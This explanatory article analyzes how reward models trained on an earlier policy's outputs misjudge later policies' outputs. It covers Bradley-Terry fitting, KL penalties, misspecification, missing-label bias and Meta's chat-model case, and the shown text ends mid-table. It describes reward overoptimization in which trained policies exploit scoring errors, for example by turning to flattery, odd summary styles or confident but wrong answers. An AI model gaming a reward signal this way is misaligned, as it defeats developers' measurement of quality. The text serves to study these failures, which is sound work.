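# Selection Bias in Reward Models Trained on Outputs from Earlier Policies

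## What does a reward model learn from, and why is that a selected sample?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training language models. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF into collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the language model against the reward model. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often establish whether an answer is right, so developers don't need a learned score in those cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat such checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, since no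 checker exists for helpfulness or tone.

The responses that people compare usually come from an earlier version of the language model than the one developers later train against the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, each version is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The old policy produced the responses that people labeled, while the new policy produces the responses that the reward model has to score during training. The labeled responses are what statisticians call a selected sample, because the process that determined which responses were included also made them differ from the new policy's responses, which are the ones of interest.

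### From comparisons to scores

A language model builds a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. To collect feedback, developers usually start from a model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers, called the old policy here. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) follows the standard setup, in which the old policy writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one.

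In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four responses at a time to get more information from each reading of the prompt. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from several policies and from the people who had written the posts. Both teams asked labelers to choose between responses instead of grading them, because Ziegler and colleagues had found that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. Choices are also noisy, and researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

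To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, with scores R(a) and R(b),

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If R(a) is 1.5 and R(b) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers a. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

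The formula implies a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one comparison it is

loss = −log sigmoid(R(winner) − R(loser)).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if the person chose b. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all comparisons, which is the same as finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues point out that if only that layer is trained, the fit reduces to a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' internal features.

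This loss averages only over the comparisons in the dataset. A kind of response that the old policy produces once in ten million attempts will almost certainly be missing from a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. The reward model will still give such a response a score, but only by generalizing from other responses.

### Training the new policy

The new policy usually begins as a copy of the old one. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. In the simplest version, no person looks at any response during this stage.

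Developers commonly limit how far the new policy moves from the old one, using a measure called Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the new policy writes, one divides the response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy comes to favor responses that were unlikely under the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 1 nat, the new policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the new policy as under the old; at 10 nats, they are about 22,000 times as probable.

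The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of that logarithm from the score:

training reward = R(response) − β · log(new probability / old probability).

With β at 0.1, a response that has become a hundred times more probable loses 0.46 points. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and keeps its outputs from differing too much from those in the reward model's training data. Ziegler and colleagues likewise wanted the policy to stay within the range where the reward model is valid.

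The penalty slows the drift but doesn't rule it out. The old policy usually also serves as the reference for the penalty. In that case, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies the old policy's probability for each response by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the old policy would write a certain response once in 100,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it one point more than it gives every other response. With β at 0.1, the optimal new policy writes that response about 18% of the time. If the extra point was a mistake, almost a fifth of the new policy's output is now an overrated response that the labelers probably never saw.

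Best-of-n sampling also optimizes against a reward model, but without further training. The old policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This counts as a new policy because its responses follow a different distribution. Its KL divergence from the old policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The old policy generated every response that best-of-n returns, but the highest-scoring response among a thousand is unusual, and labelers who compare ordinary pairs see few like it.

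### Overoptimization, and how researchers measure it

To test the effects of excessive optimization, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even though the reward model predicted more gains. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. This pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is called overoptimization.

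At the far end of that range, a KL divergence of 250 nats, the overoptimized policy wrote summaries in an odd style. One Reddit user had written, in summary, that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's version began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of quite different posts, about a landlord and a broken fridge or a roommate and the rent, also had "stubbornly", rows of question marks and a closing "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist, but it seems unlikely that the labelers had compared many in this style.

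Such experiments are expensive because every point on the curve needs new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized against these smaller models using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Because the gold model could score any response without new human judgments, they could track the gold score throughout optimization and fit curves to its rise and fall.

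Most measurements of overoptimization since then have used some version of this design. In the largest recent one, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a single fixed policy, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and labeled these with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt. For part of the experiment, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities to imitate human inconsistency. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

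A gold reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a small model may imitate a large one more easily than it could imitate a person. This is probably a greater concern for their experiment, where every model shared the GPT-3 architecture, than for the later one, which paired a Llama gold model with smaller Qwen models.

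### Labels exist only where the old policy wrote

In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had a model continue a passage of fiction by 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly 10^113 different continuations of any one passage. Their labelers made about 5,000 choices, each among four continuations. For this task, that was enough to train a policy whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. A reward model can therefore be useful even when its training data covers a tiny fraction of the possible outputs. Like every model that learns from examples, it has to generalize, and its error on held-out examples is a fair guide to its error on new cases as long as those cases come from the same source as the training examples.

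The loop breaks that condition because the old policy's probabilities determined which responses got labels, while the new policy determines which responses the reward model scores. Training also pushes the new policy toward whatever scores highest. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that a reward model trained on one policy's samples faces a large distribution shift when it evaluates samples from a very different policy. Liu and colleagues write that the optimized policy may favor outputs "rare or entirely absent" in the preference data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting difference in accuracy between the two sets of responses the reward-model generalization gap. Accuracy on a held-out test set doesn't measure this gap when the held-out comparisons also come from the old policy. The amount of harm depends on what besides the responses' text influenced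 which ones got labels, and on whether the reward model is flexible enough to fit the true reward everywhere.

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how a lender uses a scoring model to estimate each applicant's risk of default and grants loans to those who look safe. The lender later observes who repaid, but only among the people it accepted. When it builds its next scoring model from those records, it uses a sample that the previous model selected, although the new model will have to judge everyone who applies. Testing the new model on accepted borrowers makes it look better than it is. For reward models, a response corresponds to an applicant, a human label to an observed repayment, and the old policy to the earlier scoring model.

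The parallel is weakest when it comes to filling in missing labels. A bank can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by lending the money and risking the loss. Some lenders do this for a small random group, and Kozodoi and colleagues had data from such a trial, but they describe such data as very rare. With a language model, anyone who has the new policy can have it write responses and pay people to compare them at any point in training. Ziegler and colleagues did so in some of their runs, retraining the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. This can also be done in rounds, with each round's new policy becoming the old policy in the next. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta went through 15 generations of a social chat model, gathering new comparisons and fitting new reward models as they went.

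The main obstacles to collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs are money and time. The training set for the summarization experiments took thousands of hours of labelers' work. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that new comparisons would be one way to fix the reward model, but call them "both costly and time-consuming" and propose reweighting the old ones instead.

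## How does the choice of outputs distort the learned reward?

Suppose a labeler's choice depends only on the prompt and the two responses, so that a given pair would get the same judgment, apart from chance, whichever policy wrote it. Then a new policy changes the mix of inputs, but the relation between input and label stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A reward model that has learned the relation correctly will also score the new policy's responses correctly, even though they differ from the ones people labeled.

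Three things can prevent a reward model from learning how responses relate to reward. The model may be unable to fit the true reward everywhere (misspecification). The old policy may have produced too few responses of some kind. Or some feature of the responses may never have varied, so the labels contain no evidence of how much it matters. A further problem arises if something unrecorded influenced both which responses got labels and what the labels were, because this violates the assumption behind covariate shift. Collecting more labels on the old policy's responses fixes only the shortage of examples.

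### When the shift does no harm

Reward model training, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible, is a case of maximum likelihood estimation. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied how this method performs when the training inputs and the later inputs come from different distributions. They assumed a correctly specified model, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true label probabilities everywhere. With enough data, they proved, the ordinary fit has an excess loss on the new inputs of at most about

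Tr(I_new · I_old⁻¹) / n,

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Here n is the number of labeled examples, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I_old measures how precisely the old inputs determine each parameter, and I_new measures how much an error in each parameter costs on the new inputs. The bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, even if the two distributions lie far apart, provided the old inputs carry some information about every parameter. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can beat the ordinary fit by more than a constant factor. If the true reward is a straight line, for example, labels from any stretch of the line are enough to find it, and the fitted line is then right everywhere.

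Ge and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, which is what reward modeling becomes when developers train only the last layer. With d features and a shift of size r in a direction that doesn't affect the label, the error grows as (d + r²)/n. With 100 features and a shift of 30, the model would need about ten times as many labels as it would with no shift. But the proof applies only above a threshold sample size that grows as d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is about 7 × 10¹⁶ for these values. They acknowledge that this threshold may be much higher than necessary. Their theorem shows that a correct model can overcome shift alone with enough data, but it doesn't establish whether 100,000 comparisons are enough.

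They also argue that large modern models are expressive enough to count as approximately well specified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, are more cautious. They point out that even a very flexible model can be misspecified, for example when it can represent only smooth functions and the true function has jumps. They analyzed kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to highly flexible curves, and found that the fit converged to the best approximation for the training inputs. When the model could not represent the true function, this approximation generally differed from the best one for the test inputs.

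### A model that cannot fit the truth

A misspecified model can't match the true reward everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the responses in the dataset. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed this effect in 2000, and Gogolashvili and colleagues illustrate his result with a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve, an example that also applies to rewards.

Suppose a response has one feature t, such as its amount of detail relative to the old policy's average, and its true reward is t − t²/4. More detail helps until t reaches 2 and hurts after that. The old policy's values of t follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model is linear, so it can only learn that detail is good or that detail is bad. With unlimited data, least squares gives it the slope

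Cov(t, t − t²/4) / Var(t) = 1 − E[t³]/4 = 1,

because the average of t³ is zero for a distribution symmetric around zero. By the usual tests this is an excellent reward model. It accounts for 89% of the variance in true reward among the old policy's responses. The true difference between two responses is (t₁ − t₂)(1 − (t₁ + t₂)/4), so the model puts a pair in the wrong order only when t₁ + t₂ exceeds 4. That happens in 0.2% of the old policy's pairs.

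Now a developer trains a new policy against this model with a KL penalty of strength β. The optimal policy's factor of e^(R/β) shifts the distribution of detail from N(0,1) to N(m,1), where m = 1/β, so a weaker penalty leads to more detailed responses. The true mean reward becomes m − (m² + 1)/4. A line fitted to the new policy's responses would have slope 1 − m/2.

| Mean of t under the new policy (m) | KL divergence (nats) | Reward model's mean score | True mean reward | Best linear slope for these responses | Pairs the reward model orders correctly |
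|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.75 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 3.75 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.2% |

True reward peaks at m = 2 and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising at a steady rate. By m = 4, the policy is no better than at the start, and the reward model ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

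These slopes apply when labelers report differences in reward. If labelers only choose between the two outputs in a pair, a Bradley-Terry fit gives somewhat flatter slopes, about 0.9 on the old policy's pairs and −0.45 at m = 3, but the sign still changes.

More labels from the old policy wouldn't help. About 2.3% of its responses have t above 2, so 100,000 comparisons would include roughly 4,500 such responses. The evidence that too much detail hurts is already in the data, but a straight line can't fit it. Adding t² as a second feature would solve the problem, because the model could then represent the true reward. Giving extra weight to the labeled responses that the new policy favors would also change the line's slope, but would make the estimate somewhat less precise.

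Ackermann and colleagues argue that overoptimization in RLHF has this structure in general. They assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters matches the human reward exactly. The best fit to the old policy's pairs then usually differs from the best fit to the current policy's pairs, and training may fail to reach the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and reinforcement learning. They illustrated this with a two-dimensional problem whose true reward has many peaks and valleys, for which they trained a reward model with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate where the initial policy sampled, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Because a network that small is misspecified by design, the experiment shows that the mechanism can produce overoptimization, but not how strongly it acts in reward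 models with billions of parameters. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that extra capacity makes a model more robust to distribution shift because it brings the model closer to being well specified.

However, extra capacity can't remove the limits of the Bradley-Terry formula itself. Its scores put all responses in a single order, while real preferences can be circular, as Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever a Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on the distribution the responses came from.

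Suppose people prefer response a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 70% of the time. If the old policy writes all three equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. If it writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c, the comparisons between a and b mostly determine the scores, so a scores 0.85 points higher than b, with c halfway between them. A policy trained on those scores would favor a, even though people prefer c to a 70% of the time.

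### Rare responses and overestimates

A correctly specified reward model can still give very inaccurate scores to responses that the old policy seldom wrote. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with three possible responses. People like the second and third equally, but most of the training pairs compare the first with the second. The model may then score those two accurately and get only the third wrong. In this example, enough comparisons involving the third response would correct its score. Nath and colleagues instead blame the way the Bradley-Terry formula handles near-ties, but the formula can represent a tie exactly with two equal scores.

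An average error hides mistakes of this kind. Ackermann and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which showed that under distribution shift a reward model with small training error can lead to a policy with large regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the old policy writes a certain worthless response once in 100,000 attempts. The reward model gives that response a score of 2 and scores everything else perfectly. Its average error on the old policy's responses is 0.00002, too small for a developer to notice. But a policy that maximizes the score will write the worthless response every time and lose all the reward it could have earned. In general, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on a response with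 probability p under the old policy. This mismatch between a low average error and a bad new policy therefore requires an error measure that averages over the old policy's responses, an overrated response that was rare among them, and training that is free to make that response common.

If the reward model's average absolute error under the old policy is ε, and that policy gives every response at least probability p, then the error on any single response is at most ε/p, and the policy that maximizes the learned reward has regret of at most 2ε/p. For language, these bounds are usually so large that they guarantee very little, because almost every response has a tiny probability.

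A KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't restore the guarantee. If one response scores higher than all the others, which are tied, it makes up more than half of the optimal policy's output once its lead exceeds about β · log(1/p), where p is the probability that the old policy writes it. With β at 0.1, the threshold is 1.15 points for a response that the old policy writes once in 100,000 attempts, and 2.3 points for one that it writes once in ten billion. If the lead is a scoring mistake, the mistake needed for the rarer response is only twice as large but adds 50,000 times less to the average error.

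Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel on a held-out test set, but not under optimization, because training makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer. Suppose a thousand responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring response will be overrated by 3.2 points on average, even though the model has no overall bias.

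Errors like these don't necessarily make quality fall. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring of a thousand responses scores about 4.6 points above average, but its true quality is only about 2.3 points above average. True quality starts to fall when the overestimate grows faster than the score as the policy moves, which happens in the one-feature example once m passes 2.

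### Features that never varied

Ge and colleagues' bound requires the old inputs to carry some information about every parameter. If a feature has the same value in every labeled response, the inputs carry no information about its effect. The matrix I_old then has no inverse, and more examples from the same source won't give it one. With comparisons, a feature must differ between responses to the same prompt, because the loss depends only on differences in score. If the two responses in each pair share a language, the dataset can include fifty languages and still contain no direct evidence on whether people prefer answers in French or English.

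The same problem arises with features that always change together. If every more detailed response is also longer, the comparisons determine only the combined effect of detail and length. The reward model will still score a long response without detail, but that score reflects the model's architecture, starting parameters and earlier training, since the labels are compatible with many scores for it. This differs from misspecification because the true reward function may be among those that fit the data perfectly. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), which treats preference learning as a problem of cause and effect, recommends targeted interventions in how developers collect preference data. One such intervention would be to write pairs of responses that differ in length but not in detail.

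Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a clear case in a small grid world, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. Every training image contained exactly one goal, in one of two corners. They trained the reward model directly on the true reward, so the labels contained no human error. The model learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. This rule worked perfectly in training because the goal disappeared only when the agent stood on it.

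The researchers then made images by hand with different numbers of goals. With no goal, the model's output was close to 1 when it should have been 0. With two goals and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many goals, it was negative.

This didn't ruin the behavior of agents trained on the learned reward. In a version of the world with two goals, a policy trained on it did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still raised the score. But Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that deletes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true reward of zero. A feature that never varied can therefore do no harm until the new policy finds a way to vary it.

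### When nobody recorded the reason for labeling

So far, whether a comparison was labeled has depended only on the text of the prompt and the responses. Statisticians distinguish three ways in which labels can be missing, and Kozodoi and colleagues apply this distinction to lending. For reward models, the relevant population is all the comparisons that either the old or the new policy might produce. Let X be the prompt and the two responses, y the choice a person would make, and a = 1 if someone labeled the comparison.

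- Labels are missing completely at random if P(a = 1 | X, y) = P(a = 1), so that every comparison has the same chance of getting a label.
- They are missing at random if P(a = 1 | X, y) = P(a = 1 | X). The chance may depend on the text, but among comparisons with the same text it doesn't depend on the choice. Economists call this selection on observables.
- They are missing not at random if P(a = 1 | X, y) still depends on y after taking X into account. This happens when unrecorded factors affect both the labeling and the label, and it goes by the name of selection on unobservables.

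When pairs are sampled from a known old policy, labels are missing at random because the policy's probabilities determined which pairs were available to label, and those probabilities depend only on the text. If the new policy were identical to the old one and developers labeled a random subset of pairs, labels would be missing completely at random.

The lending cases suggest how to classify the labels missing from filtered pairs. Kozodoi and colleagues count labels as missing at random if a lender always follows its scoring model and documents every change to it. If staff turn down some applicants over a court judgment that isn't among the recorded attributes, the labels are missing not at random. By the same reasoning, if a documented rule drops responses over a certain length, their labels are missing at random, although the reward model gets no examples of long responses.

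A filter that depends on the labels themselves can exaggerate the difference in reward between two responses. Suppose three people judge each pair, and developers keep only the pairs on which all three agree. If each person prefers response a with probability 70%, the three agree on a 34.3% of the time and on b 2.7% of the time, so a wins 93% of the remaining comparisons. The reward model will still rank a above b, but by 2.5 points instead of 0.85, about three times the correct gap.

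Selection on unobservables biases the learned reward as well as leaving gaps in the data. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, explains that it makes the average label among selected cases differ from the average among all cases with the same recorded features. The model learns the average for the selected cases, and more data increases its confidence without correcting the error.

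In Howe's simulation, a hidden factor correlated with the noise in the outcome helped decide which points entered the training set. When the correlation was 0.9, prediction intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 64% in the regions that the selection avoided. The predictions there were off by 0.44 on average, nearly as much as the noise's standard deviation of 0.5. When the correlation was zero, the same methods worked well there. Howe trained several networks so that disagreement among them would signal uncertainty, but they all converged on the same wrong answer. Reweighting by the recorded features can't remove this kind of bias, which the economist James Heckman designed his correction to address.

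In reward modeling, this is most likely to happen with voluntary user ratings. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers signals such as a user copying an answer. People often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, even if they enjoyed it. A missing signal therefore doesn't always mean that the user was dissatisfied.

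Nie and colleagues found several such patterns in thumbs-up ratings of their social chat models. Users tended to rate the concrete answer rather than the clarifying question before it, so a model trained on the ratings favored wordy answers over questions. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the ratings rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict ratings well by detecting the use instead of evaluating the response. The team concluded that the reward models were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate responses.

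Part of this selection depends on information the developers have recorded, such as the type of task and the position in the conversation, so they could adjust for that part. The rest depends on the user's mood, patience or satisfaction, which the text only partly reveals. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* describes a related difficulty, in which users' personal objectives can shape both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer.

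Some biases in user ratings have little to do with missing labels, though. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can give to a response. The model sometimes penalized refusals even when refusing was right, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training set helped only marginally, and the developers relied on a separate safety reward instead. Ratings from every user would probably have had the same bias, since users really did dislike the refusals.

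### Features the reward model fails to represent

Selection on unobservables can occur even when a known policy wrote the responses and everything that determined their selection is in the text. A reward model bases its score on an internal summary of the text, and the summary may leave out something that matters.

Suppose labelers can tell whether an answer is correct, while the reward model can detect only whether it sounds confident. Half of the old policy's answers sound confident, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the hesitant ones. The reward model learns to favor confidence, which is reasonable for these answers. Training then teaches the new policy to sound confident all the time without making it any more accurate. Now only 65% of confident answers are correct, but the reward model gives them the same score as before because they sound just as confident.

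Correctness here acts like an unobserved variable for the reward model. It affects the label, and the share of confident answers that are correct differs between the two policies, but the model can't take correctness into account. This argument follows from the definitions, and it would take an experiment to show how often the problem occurs in practice. Kozodoi and colleagues describe a similar case in lending, where labels can become missing not at random when a lender loses access to a feature that its earlier scoring model used, for example because of new privacy rules.

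Unlike a court judgment that a lender never recorded and can't recover from its files, an answer's correctness is still a property of its text, and this difference affects the choice of remedy. Developers who have both policies can compute how probable each policy makes that text. If the new policy writes confident but wrong answers more often, they can therefore give such answers more weight in the old data, even though the reward model can't tell them apart from the correct ones.

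## How much worse do reward models judge outputs from later policies?

The most direct way to measure this decline is to train a reward model on one round of comparisons, then test it on comparisons people made after the policy changed. Nie and colleagues did this at Meta with four batches of labels, dated between September 23 and December 29, 2024, for their social chat models. They trained each new reward model from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on all the batches up to its date.

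Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses in two settings. In static chats, they read an existing conversation and compared two candidates for the last reply. In interactive chats, they talked with the character and compared two replies at every turn. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the annotators, with static chats first and interactive chats second. Random guessing would agree on 50% of pairs.

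| Reward model trained on labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October 18 | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November 18 | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December 29 | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

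On static chats, the September model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to between 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three batches. On interactive chats, it fell from 60.8% to about 50%, close to chance.

Adding new labels to the training data restored accuracy. With the October batch included, accuracy on October's static pairs rose to 72.1%, and the December model scored between 73.5% and 75.4% on all four static batches. The new data neither lowered nor raised accuracy on the older batches much. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences.

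The timing doesn't fit gradual drift very well. Accuracy on static chats dropped by 15 points within 25 days, then stayed about the same for the next ten weeks. If the policy had moved steadily away from the labeled responses, the September model should have become steadily worse. Perhaps general features of good conversation are enough to judge about 56% of these pairs correctly, and the rest of what the model had learned stopped helping after the first large change in the policy. Or the batches may have differed in ways that had little to do with the policy.

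### What else changed between batches

The responses in this study came from a pool of models or from prompts that experts had designed for rewriting replies, so a batch isn't a sample from a single policy. The team also filtered the pairs by limiting differences in features such as length and emoji count. The product was changing too. For example, the characters gained the ability to generate images after the public launch in July 2024.

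The retrained models' accuracy is good evidence that the drop from 72.5% to 57.2% did not happen because later pairs were closer in quality. These models reached 72% to 75% on the later static batches, so those pairs were about as predictable as September's. Closer pairs could have produced the whole drop without any fault in the reward model, since two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a perfect reward model would agree with labelers on 73% of pairs that differ by one point, but on only 57% that differ by 0.3 points.

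That argument works only if the test pairs were separate from the training pairs. Nie and colleagues kept training and evaluation conversations apart when they compared policies, but they don't specify a split for their table of batch accuracies. Still, a model of this size that had memorized its test pairs would probably have scored well above 75%.

Pairs can become closer only in the qualities that the September reward model scores, and retraining wouldn't rule this out. Training against that model teaches the policy to produce whatever it rewards, until both responses in a new pair have it. The September model then has little basis for choosing between them, while annotators choose by qualities it never learned to score. Its accuracy on such pairs could fall to 50% even if it still correctly scored the new responses above the old ones.

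A change in the annotators or their tastes would also make an old reward model less accurate, and retraining would fix that too. The team says it kept its guidelines consistent and changed them as little as possible. The December model's accuracy on all four batches also suggests that the labels were consistent across batches. If annotators had reversed their preferences between similar responses, a single model would have been unlikely to match both sets of labels, unless the text showed which batch a pair came from.

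Prompts are harder to separate from the policy because, in a conversation, they include the model's own earlier replies. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same checkpoint, changing only the prompts. One policy trained on conversations from the latest model's traffic, and the other on conversations from earlier versions. In a live test, the policy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth, the amount of use among people who used the product at all. Some of the drop between batches may therefore come from unfamiliar conversations, even where the replies themselves would have been easy to judge.

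Noisy labels make the drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged every pair. When the test used one randomly chosen label per pair, a reward model's accuracy stayed between 59% and 60% after training on this data. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. If 20% of the labels in each batch were wrong at random, a measured drop of 15 points would be a drop of 25 points against correct labels.

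### Version 12

Before releasing a new version, the team calculated its win rate, which is how often a reward model preferred the new version's response to the previous version's on the same prompt. The team then ran a seven-day experiment with the new version on randomly chosen users. Successful versions typically had win rates of 50% to 65%.

Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any release. On internal traffic, which came from people testing the models for Meta, its win rate was only 43.7%, meaning the reward model scored the previous version higher more often. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%. Engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the product, rose by just 0.05%.

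Nie and colleagues conclude that optimization had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. That is plausible, but they don't report the reward model's accuracy on version 12's own responses, which would test it directly. The reward model was trained on annotators' choices, while the experiment measured what users did, so a difference between annotators and users could also explain the result.

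The emojis in version 12 show how hard it is to tell whether the reward model caused a problem. The share of responses with emojis rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team later changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, and the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Version 11 was one of the most successful releases despite its many emojis, so emojis can't fully explain version 12's problems.

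The team now tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treats a large difference between user and internal traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed these limits and returned to positive results. The 65% limit is a rule of thumb for this product based on only one clear failure, and there is little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

### Tests with a fixed judge

With a gold reward model, researchers can apply the same standard of judgment as the policy changes. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, Alpaca-7B, against these smaller models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

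To identify unfamiliar responses, the researchers trained the reward model to predict each next token in the responses from its training data, in addition to scoring responses. They called a token unsupported if the model gave it almost no chance of coming next. In theory the cutoff is a probability of zero, but because the predictions are imperfect, their training method used one in 10,000. A single unsupported token makes the whole response unsupported.

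The researchers paired each response the policy wrote during training with the initial policy's response to the same prompt, then checked whether the reward model and the gold model ranked the same response higher. Their rankings matched 75.91% of the time for supported responses, about as often as on an ordinary test set, but only 58.10% of the time for unsupported responses. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

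These figures come from the run with the largest gap of three:

| Run | Agreement on supported responses | Agreement on unsupported responses | Gap in points |
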